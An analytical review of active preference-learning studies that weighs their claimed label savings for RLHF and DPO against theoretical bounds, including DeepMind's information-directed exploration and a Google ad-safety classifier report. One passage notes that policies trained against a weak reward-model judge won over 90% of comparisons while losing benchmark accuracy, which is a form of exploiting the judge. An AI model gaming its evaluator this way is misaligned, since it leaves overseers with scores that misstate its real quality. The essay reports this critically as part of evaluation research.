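*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) adds a selection step to DPO. In each round, the current model writes two responses to each of several thousand prompts, and the method picks 128 pairs for labeling. Training then restarts from the initial model, using all the pairs labeled so far. GPT-4 labeled the pairs and judged the final responses.

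The researchers recommend picking the pairs with the largest difference in predicted reward. The model is confident about these pairs, so it has a large error to correct whenever GPT-4 disagrees with it. They tested the method on completing film reviews positively and on summarizing Reddit posts. The table shows how often, averaged over nine runs, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's for reviews and to a human-written summary for Reddit posts.

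| Task | Labels | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% |

The gains are between 1 and 6 percentage points. For reviews, 512 chosen pairs did almost as well as 768 random ones, a saving of nearly a third. For summaries, 256 chosen pairs matched 512 random ones, but this doesn't establish a saving of half, because 256 random pairs did almost as well and the difference is within the margin of error. An experiment can't measure a saving precisely when performance barely changes with the number of labels.

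Earlier attempts to choose comparisons for reward models by uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, attribute this partly to repetition. Retraining a large model after every answer is impractical, so learners pick questions in batches, and the most uncertain questions are often nearly identical. With a standard method, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

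The BAL-PM method adds two scores for each candidate pair. One measures how much several small reward models disagree about the answer. The other measures how different the prompt is from those already labeled, based on the language model's internal representation of the text.

Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, revealing the answer for a pair only when the method selected it. They measured how much probability the reward model gave to people's actual choices. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same score on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which it never trained on. The saving on Reddit posts was about the same whether the underlying language model had 7, 70 or 140 billion parameters.

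Repetition was unusually wasteful in this pool of questions, because its 92,858 pairs covered only about 14,000 prompts. Developers who ask about each prompt once would avoid some of the repetition without a selection method. The savings also exclude the 33,083 labeled comparisons that the researchers used to decide when to stop training. The researchers didn't train a policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice any difference in behavior.

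Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, asked when choosing questions might fail. They simulated people making moral choices, such as which of two patients should get a kidney, and varied how well those people fit the learner's assumptions:

- If a person's values changed partway through, a learner that chose its questions recovered well when there were few features. With many features and a drastic change, it did no better than one asking random questions, and sometimes worse, because its questions depended on outdated answers.
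- If the learner assumed a very different kind of rule from the one the person used, choosing questions gave no advantage. This could happen when it fitted a weighted sum to someone who follows a decision tree.
- If people made more errors on close calls, as in the Bradley–Terry model, one of the two selection methods still beat random questions. If the person's weights themselves varied from answer to answer, selection helped only when the variation was small.

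### Selection experiments in 2026

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) tested the approach of Muldrew and colleagues on newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Its version first selects the prompts for which the model's output is most uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest difference in predicted reward. The training data covered harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. The judges ranged from a weak reward model to three models from the GPT-5 family.

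The chosen pairs had no consistent advantage over random ones. When a strong reward model judged Qwen3-1.7B, the trained model beat its starting version 50% to 60% of the time with either kind of pair. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the chosen pairs did worse.

Selection also made each round of labeling and training take about 20 times as long. That could be acceptable if each label took an expert an hour, but only if selection reduced the number of labels. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that teaching a system one Atari game cost about $36 in labor at the minimum wage and $25 in computing, so they saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels further.

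Selection did make training more stable for one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When a reward model designed for safety supplied the labels for the harmlessness task, training on random pairs lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The average drop was this large because some runs collapsed. With chosen pairs, accuracy barely changed. The difference between random and chosen pairs was much smaller for the stronger models.

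Oh and colleagues point out that they tested only one selection method, two sources of data and no model above 7 billion parameters. Methods that look for varied questions, such as BAL-PM, which they didn't test, might do better.

A month earlier, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had reported a large saving. The researchers collected responses to the UltraFeedback prompts from 30 language models of different sizes. For each prompt, a selection method used estimated rewards to pick two of the 30 responses, and another language model judged which was better. They used the labeled pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

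Two new methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, look for pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. DRTS draws two plausible sets of rewards at random, then takes the best response under one and the worst under the other. DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest plausible difference. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen in these ways outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs. The table shows the gains from the full set of prompts, in percentage points.

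| How the pairs were chosen | Average gain on four benchmarks | Gain in reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that may be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large model's response over a small model's, without judging either | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The method in the last row uses no judgments. It takes one response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It had the highest average on the benchmarks. If a method that uses no judgments can outscore one that uses 60,000, these benchmarks are a poor measure of how many judgments it takes to determine what people want.

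The saving also depends on what the labels are used for. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the result of training on the full dataset, so active selection saved only about a third of the labels.

A robotics study from September 2026 found the opposite pattern, with a clearer benefit for the reward model than for behavior. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) describe a faster way to track a neural network's uncertainty about a reward. Their method adjusts a few hundred numbers instead of all the network's weights, and updates them after each answer without reprocessing earlier answers. They tested it with 60 simulated answers on each of 12 control tasks.

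In most tasks, the version of the new method that chose its questions predicted preferences better than all the alternatives. It trained about five times as fast as a set of separate networks. But policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly across all the methods that chose their questions. None of the methods predicted preferences well when the labels came from a crowd of human annotators. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement among the annotators, since their method assumes that a single person answers.

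### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the pool of questions each study chose from. Melo and colleagues used a fixed pool with many repeated prompts, and Melikidze and colleagues used responses from 30 very different models. Both pools contained many uninformative pairs that a good method could avoid. Oh and colleagues chose among fresh responses from the model they were training, and they suggest that such responses are relevant and varied enough for random pairs to work well.

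Fresh responses can't be the whole explanation, because Muldrew and colleagues also used them and still found gains. Their models had fewer than a billion parameters and much more to learn. Oh and colleagues argue that stronger models need only a little steering, an idea they trace to LIMA, and that random pairs therefore soon provide enough. Hou and colleagues also found that stronger models gain less from RLHF. With the same reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion.

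A strong starting model doesn't always remove the benefit of selection. BAL-PM saved about a third of the labels even with a 140-billion-parameter language model. But Melo and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only small networks on top of it to predict preferences. A model with extensive language training may have little left to learn about how to respond, but still have a lot to learn about which summary a particular group of labelers will choose.

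Gains in predicting preferences may not carry over to behavior. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, always preferring the larger model's response gave the best result after DPO but the worst reward model. They succeeded with large gaps between responses, whereas the tidying robot needs near-ties to refine an estimate that is already roughly right. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning benefits more from clear examples of good and bad responses, which also produce fewer labeling errors.

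The choice of judge can hide these differences. When Oh and colleagues used a weak reward model both to provide labels and to score the results, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while losing over 10 percentage points on standard benchmarks. A method that reaches a high win rate with fewer labels may just be exploiting the judge's weaknesses sooner.

Simulated judges are also a poor guide to how many human labels a task needs. In Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except in one task where they did better and the instructions asked people to favor a robot that stood upright. If human labels are half as efficient for both random and chosen questions, the percentage of labels saved by choosing questions stays the same. But it shrinks if people find the chosen questions harder to answer, as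 Lang and Baum's volunteers did with blurred digits.

Melo and colleagues measured their saving with answers people had given before the method selected any pairs. Muldrew, Melikidze, Oh and their colleagues all used AI judges. Christiano and colleagues had people answer questions that the system chose, but used simulated answers to compare those questions with random ones. A more direct test would randomly assign people to answer either chosen or random questions, then have other people judge the resulting behavior.

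## Testing large savings claims against the bounds

Most selection experiments saved a third or half of the labels, but two reports from Google describe far larger savings. In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported that its method did as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as standard RLHF did with 200,000. The team projected that the saving would grow to a factor of 1,000. In August 2025, two Google Ads employees reported cutting the training data for classifying unsafe ads by a factor of up to 10,000.

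A saving is a ratio of two counts, and a lower bound limits only the smaller one. The baseline can waste any number of labels, so a very large ratio doesn't contradict a theorem by itself. Five questions help in judging such a claim:

1. What is the target? A high win rate may take far fewer labels than accurate reward weights.
2. What is the baseline, and what else changed? If the new method also uses better labelers or a different training procedure, the choice of questions doesn't explain the whole saving.
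3. Who or what gave the answers, and who judged the result?
4. What range of label counts did the researchers measure?
5. Which bound applies to each count? If both counts grow at the same rate as the target tightens, the saving is a constant factor. If the baseline's count grows faster, the saving increases as the learner collects more labels.

### The DeepMind experiment

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that could already follow instructions. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, with one choice between two responses for each prompt. They simulated the choices instead of asking people. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored both responses, and a random draw with the Bradley–Terry probability picked the winner.

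The target was a win rate on 1,000 new prompts, defined as the average probability that the same simulator prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. The researchers compared four algorithms.

| Algorithm | Source of the two responses | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting model | After all the choices |
| Periodic RLHF | The latest policy | After every 25,600 choices |
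| Online RLHF | A random two of 16 responses from the current policy | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed exploration | The most informative two of 16 responses from the current policy | After every 64 choices |

The last algorithm adds 100 small networks, called heads, to its reward model to find the most informative pair of responses. The heads start from different random weights and train on the same choices, so their predictions tend to agree where the data make the answer clear and disagree elsewhere. Each head predicts the probability of each choice. From the 120 pairs that sixteen responses form, the algorithm selects for labeling the one for which these predictions vary most.

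For example, one prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The heads disagree least about the responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, so a choice between them reveals almost nothing about the right answer. They disagree most about "positive" and "Neutral."

Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. These counts exclude the simulator's verdicts that the researchers used for tuning. Offline RLHF alone required about 20,000 of those, because the researchers chose its final policy from about 20 saved versions by comparing each with the starting model on 1,000 prompts.

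### Online training and the choice of questions

The difference between online RLHF and information-directed exploration is the best measure of how much choosing questions adds, because the two algorithms train in nearly the same way. Information-directed exploration has a larger main head, but Asghari and colleagues found that a larger head didn't help the other algorithms.

The step from offline to online RLHF is harder to interpret because several things change at once. Online RLHF samples responses from the current policy instead of the starting model. Each policy update uses the best and worst of 16 responses, while offline RLHF uses random pairs. The online updates also include a second batch of prompts that need no labels. Online RLHF also adds a small positive constant to the training signal, and without this "affirmative nudge", performance collapsed partway through training. Some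 of the saving may therefore come from better use of the labels.

Asghari and colleagues show the four win rates as curves and don't give a numerical split. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, concludes from the comparison that periodic and online RLHF help but don't close the gap. But periodic RLHF can't help at 20,000 choices, because it is still collecting its first 25,600 choices from the starting model.

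The savings from online training and from the choice of questions multiply, so if the two contributed equally to a tenfold saving, each would be worth a factor of about 3.2. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at factors of 2 to 5. If choosing questions saved that much here, online training would account for the rest, from a factor of 5 (if choosing questions saved a factor of 2) down to a factor of 2 (if it saved a factor of 5). Both the equal split and these unequal ones are plausible, but none has been measured.

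Choosing among 120 pairs can easily reduce the number of labels needed by a constant factor. If 80% of random pairs are as uninformative as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", avoiding them cuts the number of labels by a factor of five. A study by Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from choosing pairs, but it used a different selection rule and didn't update the model after every 64 answers.

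The simulator also makes the problem easier than it would be with people. Its answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and its preferences never change or conflict with another rater's. It also scores the results, so a method can gain by exploiting its mistakes. With human raters, developers would have to collect answers and update the models about 310 times to use 20,000 choices, while with offline RLHF they can collect all the answers at once.

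### Bits and exponents

The measured result is consistent with every counting bound, since 20,000 choices can carry up to 20,000 bits. If the simulator chose the lower-scoring response 27% of the time on every pair, the choices would still carry up to about 3,200 bits, far more than the 208 bits in the update that raised a model's score on grade-school mathematics.

If both algorithms end up with the same information about the simulator's preferences, each of the 200,000 offline choices contributed at most 0.1 bits on average. An average this low is possible when many pairs contain two equivalent responses or two poor ones.

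The projection is that 1 million choices will match 1 billion offline. It comes from fitting the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to each algorithm's win rate w after n choices, with separate values of a and b. Under this formula, the remaining gap to a 100% win rate shrinks as a power of n. When two such curves have the same win rate, the number of offline labels is proportional to a power of the number of online labels. The two headline figures imply an exponent of

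log(1,000,000,000 / 200,000) / log(1,000,000 / 20,000) = log 5,000 / log 50 ≈ 2.2.

Each doubling of the online labels therefore multiplies the number of offline labels needed to match them by about 4.5, and the saving by about 2.3. The exponent is approximate because the measured figures are "fewer than 20K" and "more than 10x". If the saving at 20,000 labels were 15x, the exponent would be about 2.1.

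The table extrapolates a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to 1 million labels. Over that range, small changes in the exponent have large effects on the projected saving.

| Exponent | Offline labels matching 1 million online | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 |
| 2 | 500 million | 500 |
| 2.18 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 billion | 3,500 |

The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one choice for each, so it could measure at most 200,000 labels. The projected billion offline labels is 5,000 times that number, and the online figure is at least five times it. As The Weekly Salt points out, the factor of 1,000 comes from extending fitted curves.

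The win-rate curves must eventually level off, because some prompts have a short correct answer that the starting model already gives, and even the best possible policy wins only half of those comparisons. If 10% of the test prompts are like this, no win rate can exceed 95%, although the formula predicts that every algorithm will eventually pass it. The predicted saving could therefore be too small or too large. No number of offline labels will match the online result if offline RLHF levels off first, but if information-directed exploration does, offline RLHF can catch up and the saving will shrink.

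The researchers could partly test the formula on data they already have by fitting it to the first 50,000 offline choices and predicting the win rate at 200,000. That would still leave a factor of 5,000 between the test and the projection.

### Which theorems allow the saving to grow

An exponent of 2.2 requires the offline count to grow much faster than the online count. The theorem that best supports this concerns coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* compares offline learning with a version of DPO that collects new comparisons from its latest policy in each round. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the number of features, reaching an error of ε in the weights takes

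- at least C/ε² comparisons offline
- the larger of R²/ε² and C·ln(R/ε) comparisons on-policy.

Here R limits the length of the weight vector, and C is large when the starting model or policies near it rarely produce informative responses. The first on-policy round needs more comparisons to make up for this poor coverage, because no better policy exists yet. Those comparisons improve the policy, which then produces more informative responses for the next round. Each round reduces the error by a constant factor, so the number of rounds grows only with ln(R/ε).

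The table uses R = 10 and C = 100,000, chosen so that the largest saving is 1,000.

| Error in the weights | Offline | On-policy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 million | 460,000 | 22 |
| 0.03 | 110 million | 580,000 | 190 |
| 0.01 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 100 billion | 100 million | 1,000 |

As the error shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the offline count grows a hundredfold while the on-policy count only about doubles. That is an exponent of about 6, so 2.2 is well within what the theorem allows. Below 0.01, both counts grow as 1/ε², the exponent falls to 1, and the saving stays at C/R². Nobody has measured C or R for the Gemma model, so we can't tell whether its saving would stop growing at 20, 1,000 or some other factor.

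The theorem also applies only loosely to the experiment. Its offline bound is for the worst case, where the starting model is constructed to have poor coverage. The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and its algorithm has no separate reward model. In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, online methods without a reward model did better than offline RLHF but much worse than online RLHF with a reward model.

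The theorem supports a growing saving from online training alone, because it doesn't require the learner to choose informative pairs. The same paper analyzes a method for choosing responses that removes C from the bound. In each of two rounds, half the comparisons come from the current policy and half from a design computed in advance to cover every direction. This method takes about dR²/ε² comparisons for d features. The saving over offline learning can be very large, but it is a constant factor, since both counts grow as 1/ε². Computing the design requires considering all possible responses to every prompt, which is impossible for a language model.

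The exponent can also depend on the margin, which is how quickly answers become reliable away from a tie. Suppose a person's answers about volume settings become more reliable in proportion to the distance from the cutoff, and the learner doesn't know the exact shape of the reliability curve. To locate the cutoff to within a small distance δ, the learner needs about 1/δ² answers about settings roughly that close to it. An active learner can ask all its questions there. Only a share of about δ of random questions falls there, so a passive learner needs about 1/δ³ answers, which is the active count raised to the power 1.5.

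An exponent of 2.2 would require the reliability of answers to rise much faster near a tie, roughly as the 0.4 power of the distance from it. The simulator follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which reliability near a tie rises in proportion to the difference in reward. If the learner knows this model and the features, answers to questions far from the cutoff also help to locate it. Both counts then grow as 1/δ², as in the Fisher-information bound, and the saving is a constant factor.

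A fair comparison must also account for the help that favorable margins give passive learners. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) reviews results in which passive learners beat their usual worst-case rate under such conditions. In Zhao and Jun's example with one weak preference among d features, the saving approaches a factor of d as that preference gets weaker, but does not exceed it.

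Fast rates near the starting policy don't produce a growing saving either, because the improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε that Wu and colleagues prove for penalized policies applies both offline and online. Comparing a penalized online learner with an unpenalized offline one would give an exponent of 2, close to the projected figure, but mostly because of the penalty.

The DeepMind algorithms don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. They penalize the policy for moving away from a running average of its own recent weights, which doesn't limit how far it can move from the starting model over many updates.

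Wu and colleagues also tested whether seeking out uncertain responses improves on following the current estimate. In small simulations with six actions, both approaches improved at very similar rates, and following the estimate had slightly higher total regret. This is consistent with exploration helping by a constant factor, although with six actions there is little to explore.

### The ad-safety report

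*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes classifiers that detect clickbait and other ads that violate Google's policies. The classifiers are meant to agree with policy experts, as measured by Cohen's kappa.

The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the policy and labels a large collection of ads.
2. An algorithm groups similar ads within each label and looks for places where the "clickbait" and "benign" groups overlap.
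3. Experts judge pairs of very similar ads that received different labels, with priority for pairs that represent more of the collection.
4. Half or more of the expert labels train the next version of the model, the rest test it, and the process repeats until agreement stops improving.

The baseline used about 100,000 crowdsourced labels for each of two tasks. The new method trained models on about 400 expert-labeled ads for the simpler task and 250 for the more complex one. The table shows each model's agreement with the experts.

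| Model and task | Crowdsourced labels | Expert labels on chosen ads |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, simpler task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, more complex task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, simpler task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, more complex task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

These figures imply 250 to 400 times fewer training examples, which is well short of the claimed 10,000. The method also used about 250 test ads for the simpler task and 150 for the more complex one, and pairs of experts rated the ads. If two experts judged every training and test ad, the totals are about 1,300 and 800 judgments, or 77 and 125 times fewer than the crowd gave. Krause and Chang attribute the larger reduction, "up to four orders of magnitude", to bigger models in production, but they give no data for those models.

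The smaller model's results show how such a ratio can misleadingly suggest a huge saving in labels. The model did equally well with both datasets, but its agreement with the experts was so low that its size may have been the limit. If so, a few hundred crowdsourced labels might have worked just as well.

For the larger model, the researchers changed who labeled the ads, how many of the ads were unsafe, and how the ads were chosen, all at the same time. The experts' labels clearly differed from the crowd's. The experts agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.8, while the crowd agreed with them at only 0.59 on the simpler task and 0.41 on the more complex one. Krause and Chang say that labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably, but the experts reached only 0.78 on the more complex task.

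But label quality doesn't fully explain the result. A model that copied the crowd perfectly would have scored 0.59 and 0.41, slightly better than the expert-trained model's 0.56 and 0.38. The baseline models scored much lower because they didn't reproduce the crowd's judgments on these ads.

The share of unsafe ads may be part of the reason. About 40% of the expert-labeled ads were unsafe, compared with about 5% of the crowdsourced ones, and less than 1% of real traffic is clickbait. Finding 160 clickbait ads by labeling random traffic would take at least 16,000 labels, while a chosen set of 400 ads can contain all 160. This accounts for a 40-fold reduction in labels compared with random traffic, or 8-fold compared with the crowdsourced data.

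The theory of pools predicts savings of this kind when one class is rare. Here, a pretrained model searched for unsafe ads using a written description of the policy. The model didn't need to be accurate, because it only had to find a pool in which unsafe ads were common.

No theorem about choosing questions covers the full comparison, because the two groups of labelers applied different standards and differed in reliability. Krause and Chang would need experts to label a few hundred randomly chosen ads, and another few hundred chosen only to include enough unsafe ones, to isolate the effect of selection.

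The test ads were also unusually confusing, since the method chose them in the same way as the training ads, so the scores don't show how often the classifier would be wrong on ordinary traffic. On the more complex task, the score of 0.38 has a standard error of roughly 0.08 because the test set had about 150 ads. The improvement on that task is therefore less certain than on the simpler one.

### Classifying the claims

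In the table, theory matches a claim if a theorem predicts that kind of saving under similar conditions, even if it can't predict how large the saving is.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20,000 simulated choices match 200,000 offline (Asghari and colleagues) | Measured and matched by theory | Better coverage and fewer wasted pairs can both save labels |
| The saving grows with the number of labels | Matched by theory over a limited range | Coverage allows growth up to a ceiling that nobody has measured |
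| 1 million choices match 1 billion offline | Beyond the measurements | The offline figure is 5,000 times the largest tested |
| Human raters would produce the same saving | Beyond the measurements | One simulator gave all the answers and judged the results |
| A few hundred expert labels beat 100,000 crowdsourced ones (Krause and Chang) | Measured for the larger model, not covered by theory | The labelers and the mix of ads changed along with the selection method |
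| Production systems need up to 10,000 times fewer labels | Beyond the reported measurements | The report gives no production data |
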